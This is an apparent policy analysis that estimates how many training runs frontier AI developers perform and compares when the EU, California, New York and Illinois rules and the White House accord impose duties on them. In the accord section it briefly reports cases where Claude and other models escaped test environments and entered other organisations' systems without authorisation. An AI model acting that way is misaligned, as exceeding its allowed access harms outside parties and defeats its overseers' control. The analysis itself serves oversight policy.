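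METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only statistical uncertainty within one method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

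Unreleased models affected the result, and an outsider who counts launches would miss them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the Mythos model was a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that argument hard to defend.

METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the share is below half, using a model in which

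software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. With compute fixed, doubling labour speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5, because researchers run out of chips to test their ideas on. To double the rate of progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and that this extra compute deserves much of the credit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because compute for training and compute for experiments can grow at different rates, and because how to assign credit for chips that a company bought because its agents could use them is partly a matter of definition.

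Tadepalli's model also helps us think about the number of runs, whichever side is right about the 80%. Progress can double without the number of runs doubling, for example if researchers choose better experiments. The number of runs times their average size also can't exceed the chip-hours available, however many experiments agents propose. If the chips were already busy and agents start ten times as many runs on them, the average run has to be a tenth of the size. Agents therefore probably increase small runs much faster than large ones.

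Most of the evidence that would settle how far this has gone is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take that finding largely on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

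Some voluntary reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. None of these measures is a count of runs. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's access to Anthropic is an improvement, but it was also voluntary.

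A rule could accept one entry for an agent's whole project, as it could for a sweep, if the entry also lists the person who assigned the task and the agent's compute limit. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report that no employee had decided on a given run.

### An order of magnitude

A frontier developer probably starts something like a million runs a year, including evaluations. This estimate is inferred from other organisations' clusters, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

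This estimate starts with the number of jobs. Meta's two research clusters together received jobs at an average rate of about 4.2 million a year. Seren received GPU jobs at a rate of 1.3 million a year with less than a tenth of Meta's chips, and one week of jobs on the *BootSeer* cluster scales up to about 1.5 million a year. Today's frontier developers have far more chips than any of these clusters, and agents to keep those chips in use. A range of 3 million to 30 million jobs a year seems reasonable. The low end assumes that a frontier developer submits slightly fewer jobs than Meta's researchers did, and the high end assumes that it submits about seven times as many.

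One detail from Anthropic roughly fits. *When AI builds itself* mentions a routine upgrade that began crashing "tens of thousands of training jobs". With 20,000 jobs running at any one time, the total would be about 7 million a year if each lasted a day, or about one million if each lasted a week. This is a weak check because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the jobs were large or whether the number includes repeated attempts.

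Converting jobs to runs requires counting a job and its restarts as one run and excluding false starts. On RSC-1, 60% of jobs completed, or about 1.7 jobs for each completed one. The retry chains in *From Detection to Recovery* averaged six attempts. Dividing the number of jobs by a factor of two to ten gives 300,000 to 15 million runs.

Some differences between these clusters and a frontier developer's raise the estimate, and others lower it. Meta's RSC clusters served many research projects at once, so they probably ran more small jobs per chip than the clusters of a company that reserves most of its hardware for a few large models. But frontier developers test their models more heavily than the Shanghai lab did in 2023. The estimate also leaves out automatic tests that never pass through the cluster's scheduler.

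Most of these runs would not train anything. If evaluations made up the same share of runs as on Kalos, only about 70,000 of a million runs would not be evaluations, and most of those would be ablations and trial runs.

An inspectorate with good records could handle even a million runs. Sorting them by hand at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or nine people working full time for a year. AI agents could quickly increase the number of runs. If a developer had 10,000 agents and each started one experiment an hour, day and night, they would start 88 million runs in a year, and sorting those by hand would take about 800 people.

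## Estimating runs from a compute budget

A developer's chips limit how much computing it can do. Outsiders rarely see records of the jobs a developer runs, but they can learn something about its chips from its electricity use and spending. They can then work out the most runs of a given size that the developer could complete.

### The formula

The calculation divides the arithmetic a developer can do in a given period by the arithmetic that one run takes:

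possible runs = (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × share of capacity) ÷ FLOP per run

Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents, meaning AI chips of any type whose total performance equals that of a million H100s. At the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 35% utilisation, these chips perform 3.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take all of them about 289,000 seconds, or 3.3 days, so the developer could complete about 109 such runs in a year. Runs of this size are still large, since Anthropic reports that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute.

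A real developer would divide its chips between several kinds of work. If it gave 10% of its capacity to final training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each and the rest to experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each, it could complete about 11 large runs and 9,800 small ones in a year. It could do the large runs one after another on 100,000 chips, with each taking about 33 days.

Even these "small" runs would each use three to seven times as much arithmetic as SmolLM3's main run. The number of experiments that fit into the same 90% of capacity depends almost entirely on how large each one is:

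| FLOP per experiment | H100-hours per experiment | Possible experiments per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 8 million | 980 |
| 10²⁴ | 800,000 | 9,800 |
| 10²² | 8,000 | 980,000 |
| 10²¹ | 800 | 9.8 million |

The formula is therefore much more useful for large runs than for small ones. A developer with this fleet can complete at most 109 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more in a year, and an inspectorate could plan its staffing around that number. When runs of all sizes are counted, the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

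### Where the inputs come from

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the chips used by five developers at the end of 2025. The estimates include chips that serve users as well as those for research and training.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
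| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate of OpenAI's chips starts from the company's disclosure that it would have 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this to chips. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.3 million of them. Newer Nvidia chips do more arithmetic per watt, so accounting for OpenAI's mix of chips, which Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales, raises the estimate to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

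Anthropic's number is less certain because it relies on a competitor's claim. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but doesn't settle on one.

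An outsider also has to count the chips a developer uses, not the chips it owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built for itself. Counting by owner would credit those chips to xAI instead of Anthropic.

These fleets have grown quickly in 2026. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach five to six gigawatts by the end of the year, and infers that their computing capacity would roughly quadruple. That would give OpenAI about seven million H100-equivalents.

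Spending also gives an estimate of the number of chips. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites a figure of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 from Anthropic's stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, though this covers "compute and infrastructure" and may include costs that the second-quarter figure doesn't. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour, $10 billion would rent between 1.5 million and 3 million H100s for the quarter. The $567 billion in Forlini's title is much harder to convert because it adds up contracts that start in different years, some of which last 20 years.

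*Peak rate.* A chip's peak rate depends on the numerical precision used. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit performance, which peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on an H100. The example above uses the 16-bit peak, which is half as high, because Denain and Wu assume 16-bit training unless a developer states otherwise. Using the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run would wrongly double the count.

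*Utilisation.* The 35% in the example is the top of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, so 109 runs is optimistic. At 15%, the bottom of the range, the same fleet could complete 47 runs. RL usually gets less arithmetic out of each chip, because the model has to generate long answers before it can be trained on them. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20% for RL in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, the fleet could complete only 16 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

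In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the chips that trained Olmo 3 and found that the chips updating the model during RL sat idle about 75% of the time while other chips generated answers.

*Seconds.* A year has about 31.5 million seconds, but a growing developer doesn't have all its year-end chips for the whole year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. If that growth was exponential, the average was about 900,000, roughly half the year-end figure.

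*Share of capacity.* Serving users takes up much of a large developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion cloud bill for 2025, or about 60%, on training models, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Anthropic has also released a first snapshot of its own compute allocation and plans to let outside evaluators monitor it from inside the company, so these shares could soon be easier to check.

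With an average of 900,000 chips in 2025, half of them used for R&D, and 35% utilisation, OpenAI could have done at most 49 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP that year. This limit ranges from about 15 to 62 across Epoch AI's interval for the fleet size and the full range of pretraining utilisation.

*FLOP per run.* The other inputs together leave an uncertainty of about a factor of four, but possible run sizes vary far more. Meta's smallest training runs for planning Llama 3, for example, used about 17 million times less compute than a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Whoever applies the formula has to choose a run size, and knowing the hardware doesn't help them choose.

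### GPT-4-sized runs in one data centre

Epoch AI has also expressed capacity as a number of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, compared estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4 with the capacity of the largest data centre at the time, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The site could complete 23 runs of that size each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took.

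Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double these numbers by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or about one every three hours, by the end of 2027.

No developer needs to train 225 copies of GPT-4 a month, but the comparison shows how quickly a run can go from being a developer's main project to being small enough for an experiment. A drafter who assumed that GPT-4-sized runs were rare would have been about right in 2022. By the end of 2025, a developer could complete one in a day or two at a single site.

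### How much spending goes to final runs

In the example, 10% of capacity went to final runs, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Spending period | Release period of models | Share spent on final runs |
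|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 12.3% |

The release period starts and ends one quarter after the spending period, because developers pay for training before they release the result. For each released model, Denain and Wu converted an estimate of its training compute into GPU-hours and multiplied those by a price. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, for example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million. Since nobody outside the companies knows the true utilisation or price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. They then divided the total for all final runs by the company's reported R&D spending.

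OpenAI's share comes from an earlier estimate, and both parts of it are uncertain. Epoch AI relied on press reports that OpenAI would spend $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute, which the company was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 8%. If the $1 billion was the full amount, the share would be 12%.

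The cost of the final runs depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Combining the low values with the low price gives $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be only 24% of R&D spending, so the finding that final runs account for a minority of that spending seems to hold.

MiniMax's share is less certain because its video model Hailuo 02 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share drops to about 12%. That figure is somewhat too low, since it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the experiments behind them in the total. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

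Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

All three percentages are shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs took 10% of spending at 35% utilisation, and everything else ran at 15%, the final runs would account for about 21% of the FLOP. Someone using the capacity formula should either adjust the share this way or do the whole calculation in chip-hours.

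The spending that Denain and Wu count outside final runs includes small experiments, synthetic data that models write for other models to learn from, and the training of models that the company never released. An unreleased model can take as much compute as a released one. Dividing the remaining 90% of capacity into equal experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP, as the example did, could therefore hide some of the runs that an inspector would most want to find.

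### What Ai2 measured

Ai2 is one of the few developers that report their development compute separately, and it measured chip-hours directly instead of inferring them from accounts. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) also gives the number of development runs for Ai2's earlier OLMo models. The 813 runs took 680,000 of the 1.65 million total GPU-hours, an average of about 840 GPU-hours per run.

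Model size was a poor predictor of how much compute a run used. Experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters averaged about 1,450 GPU-hours, twice as many as those on 7-billion-parameter models. The paper also counts six unreleased models among its 13 final training runs, although Ai2 trained them for internal experiments. Under Denain and Wu's definition, those six would count as development instead.

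For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found in 2026 that development took 82.2% of 8.34 million GPU-hours, and the final runs took the rest. That is double the share for the earlier models, where development took 41% of GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues give the earlier share as about 50% of total compute, but this misstates the 2025 finding that development had about half the environmental impact *of the final training*.

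Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages in Olmo 3's training, each of which needed its own experiments. Their data partly support this. Development took over 91% of GPU-hours in every stage after pretraining, and the final runs in the stage for refining the data mix took only 62,000 of that stage's 2.48 million GPU-hours. But development also took 68.5% of pretraining hours, well above its 41% share of the whole earlier project. More stages can't explain that part of the increase, so Ai2 must also have experimented more heavily within pretraining.

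It is encouraging that Olmo 3's 17.8% falls within Denain and Wu's range of 10 to 23%, but the two studies don't count the same compute. Ai2's percentage leaves out 4.9 million hours on AMD chips used to generate training data. Including them would lower the final runs' share to about 11%, though an hour on one of those chips is worth less than an hour on an H100. The share can also be much higher. For Hugging Face's SmolLM3, ablations took only 29% of the combined time for ablations and the main run.

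### From possible runs to actual runs

The formula can be tried with a measured run size from Ai2's records. If a developer with a million H100-equivalents spent 90% of its capacity on experiments of Ai2's average size, it could complete about 9.4 million of them in a year. Ai2 also did about 63 development runs for each final run, and applying that ratio to the example's 11 final runs gives only about 700 development runs.

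Both calculations use the same 813 runs. The first assumes that a developer with a larger budget runs more experiments of the same size, and the second assumes that it runs the same number of larger ones. The truth is probably in between, but the two results differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The estimate of a million runs a year, based on job records, also falls between them, so it is consistent with the capacity formula, but such a wide range provides little support for it.

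Capacity is also weak evidence of how a developer used its chips. Some chips may have sat idle or generated data, and neither counts as a run. A developer with enough capacity for 49 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP may have completed two or none.

The size of a compute budget is an even weaker guide to risk. MiniMax spent less than 3% as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, over slightly different periods. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. An inspector who ranked developers by spending would put MiniMax far below OpenAI, even if this distillation had given its models dangerous capabilities.

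## Finding the event that triggers each legal duty

A developer may complete a million runs a year and have to tell a government about one of them, or none. The answer depends on the events that legislators chose as triggers, and the start of a run is rarely among them. Most duties on AI developers fit one pattern:

covered developer + covered model + event → duty, by a deadline

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A frontier model is one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and RL. The trigger for the report is deployment, which means making the model available to a third party. Giving it to an outsider mainly for development or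 evaluation doesn't count. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, and let an outside evaluator test it, without having to publish this report.

The definition of the developer matters as much. Several of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but no sales isn't large in this sense, however much compute it uses.

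### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches duties to two moments in a model's life, and the earlier one triggers a notice. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble explains that developers have to allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run.

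This is probably the earliest trigger in any law now in force. But the developer doesn't need permission and can start training without waiting for a reply to the notice.

Most of the other duties depend on placing the model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Providers of all general-purpose models must then have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

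Lawyers can argue both ways about whether these duties cover a model that never leaves the company. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for those purposes. On this narrow reading, a developer could use a powerful model to design its successor and have no duty except, perhaps, to give notice. But Article 55 covers risks that come from a model's development as well as its use, and the preamble, which exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, so I find the narrow reading somewhat stronger, and a drafter who wants to cover internal deployment shouldn't rely on this text.

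The guidelines are clearer about updates. Everything the provider does to a model after its main pretraining run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that receives ten RL updates is therefore still one model and needs one notice, although the provider must keep its documentation and risk assessment current. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

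### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 covers unreleased models by regulating the companies that train them. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations on it. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", though the law lets the company decide what counts as extensive.

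A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office. The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that makes no assessment in a quarter has nothing to summarise. Skipping assessments altogether is harder, because the developer must follow its published framework and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

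A critical safety incident also triggers a reporting duty, even if the model isn't public. Frontier developers must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so someone could steal an unreleased checkpoint without triggering the 15-day deadline.

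A company that updates a frontier model must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of the model. The law doesn't define that phrase, so careful lawyers could disagree about whether it would cover extra RL like Ai2's for Olmo 3.1 Think if that model were large enough for the law to apply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. It uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use follow SB 53's. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for incident reports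 and a new state office where large developers must register. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The audit is due whether or not there has been a launch, a training run or an incident, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping a model in-house or by calling a new model an update. But staff may have trained a model, used it for ten months and replaced it before the auditor arrives. The auditor will learn about that model only if the audit's scope and the company's records include it.

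### Two designs that aimed earlier

Under President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, planning a training run was enough to trigger a reporting duty. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. Companies had to describe any ongoing or planned training, how they protected the training process and the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered owners of large computing clusters, whether or not they trained models.

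In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put this on a regular schedule. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. The notice would be due 15 days after the quarter ended. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would still have to say so in each of the next seven quarters. The bureau thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

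The proposal had an advantage over the EU's notice because it depended on the training run and did not mention a market. But it counted each run separately, so a developer that split its training into two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations might have argued that neither was reportable. The bureau never made the rule final, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

California's SB 1047 would have gone beyond reporting for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down fully and write a safety and security protocol. Before using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer would have had further duties, including assessing whether it could cause critical harm. That wording would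 have covered internal deployment without defining it.

SB 1047 was also the most precise about updates. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model, and the developer would have had to meet the pre-training duties again. Smaller changes would have produced a "derivative" of the old model. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, has the same compute threshold but no pre-training duties.

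| Rule | Covers | Event | Deadline | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notice | Models over 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider passes the threshold or learns that it will | Two weeks | Yes, if meant for the EU market |
| EU AI Act: evaluation and other duties | Same | Placing on the EU market | From that date | Disputed |
| SB 53: framework | Large frontier developers | Starting to train a model meant to exceed 10²⁶ | None stated; yearly review | Yes |
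| SB 53: transparency report | Models over 10²⁶ | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | At or before deployment | No |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Calendar | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Yes |
| SB 53: incident report | Models over 10²⁶ | Discovering an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes |
| RAISE Act: incident report | Models over 10²⁶ | Learning of an incident | 72 hours | Yes |
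| SB 315: audit | Large frontier developers | Calendar | Yearly from 2028 | Depends on the audit's scope |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Models over 10²⁶ | Planned or ongoing training | Continuing reports | Yes |
| Quarterly rule (never final) | Runs over 10²⁶ | Run under way or planned within six months | 15 days after the quarter | Yes |
| SB 1047: safeguards (vetoed) | Models over 10²⁶ and $100 million | Start of training | Before the start | Yes |
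| SB 1047: risk assessment (vetoed) | Same | First real use, inside or outside | Before that use | Yes |

None of these rules has an evaluation as its trigger, so even a test of a dangerous model requires no notice of its own.

### The White House accord

Federal policy in 2026 has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a framework for working with developers before they release frontier models more widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). A voluntary framework for government review followed in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government hasn't published it, so outsiders can't look up what triggers a review.

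The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is public and two pages long. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

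- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensures that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
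- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers more of a model's life than any state law does, since it applies during training and the promise about hacking isn't tied to any stage. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects that promise to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluations, the short tests that the statutes don't single out, and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

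The accord, though, sets no compute threshold or deadline for its four layers, and no event triggers a particular check. An auditor who assesses whether controls operate "as intended" is comparing them with the company's own intentions, which may be modest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino, although Free Press Journal describes the layers as mandatory. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

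### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation now, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises how each would work and says they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

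A company would have to assess risk every time a frontier model started training or internal use, as well as at release. This would restore SB 1047's early trigger and add a clear one for internal deployment. The law would still be hard to draft. If it required an assessment whenever "training starts", the same model could need one assessment or fifty, unless the law counted restarts as part of the run and set a minimum size for updates that require a new assessment.

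Testing by government or licensed third parties would come with the power to block both releases and internal training, a much stronger power than the Commission gets from an Article 52 notice. Embedded evaluators, modeled on bank supervisors, would have access like an employee's and would need no trigger because they would already be inside the company. Amodei writes that the White House accord "advocated similar steps", but this seems to overstate what the accord asks for, since an auditor who visited once a year could satisfy its third layer.

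The speed limit would apply once a company had trained a significantly more capable model. The company would then have to wait before using that model to improve the next one. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician and AI-risk writer Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly short. If, as Häggström supposes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, six such waits would add only 84 days.

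The wording worries me more than the length. Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, covers the first 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". But staff can use a checkpoint before training ends, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos, so a company could do weeks of research with a nearly finished model before the wait begins. If the law started the wait at the first checkpoint that passed a set capability test, it would close most of this gap, though somebody would have to run the test often enough to catch that checkpoint.

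The fifth principle would use capability thresholds to block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security hadn't kept up. No one can measure a model's capabilities before its training begins, so a block on training would have to rely on a forecast or take effect partway through a run.

Amodei's proposals could also affect the state laws. In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposed federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's proposed framework. By November, Amodei was arguing that any federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees and would allow preemption only of what a federal law already covers. If Congress chose broad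 preemption, the California, New York and Illinois triggers could all disappear. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

### One model under every law

Suppose it is 2029 and the laws haven't changed. A Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue decides to build a model called Heron and sell it in the United States and Europe. The company used less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train each of its earlier models.

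In January and February, the company's researchers train 2,000 small models to choose a model design. No law in force requires the company to do anything at this stage, and neither of the two earlier regulatory designs would have applied to experiments of that size.

On 1 March, managers approve a pretraining run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to start on 1 June and last 60 days. The company now knows that Heron will pass the European threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, eleven weeks before the run begins. Biden's order would also have applied to the plan, and under the proposed quarterly rule the first notice would have been due on 15 April.

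SB 1047 would have required the company to have its shutdown capability, security and written protocol in place before training started, so its first deadline would have been 1 June. The first California and New York duties also apply from that day, because the company has begun to train a frontier model and its revenue makes it large. It needs a published framework, and it also has to register in New York. Illinois's annual audit requirement presumably applies from then on too, although the first audit may be months away.

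The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its fifth day and 10²⁶ on its fiftieth. Neither crossing changes the company's legal duties, because it had already declared its intentions. If managers had approved only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then decided in August to add a long RL run, California's duties would have begun with that decision. To check whether the company had planned the RL run from the start, an inspector would need the planning documents, since the cluster's records show only what ran.

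In August, staff start using Heron to write code. California and New York expect summaries of any assessment of the risks from this use, with the first due within about three months. The EU's position is unclear, for the reasons above. SB 1047 and Amodei's first principle would both have required a risk assessment before this use began. In September, an outside laboratory tests Heron. California doesn't count this testing as deployment.

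The company launches Heron in the United States on 1 October and publishes its transparency reports for California and New York the same day. It launches in Europe on 1 December. The EU's market duties clearly apply only from that date, nine months after the Commission learned that the model was coming and two months after the US launch.

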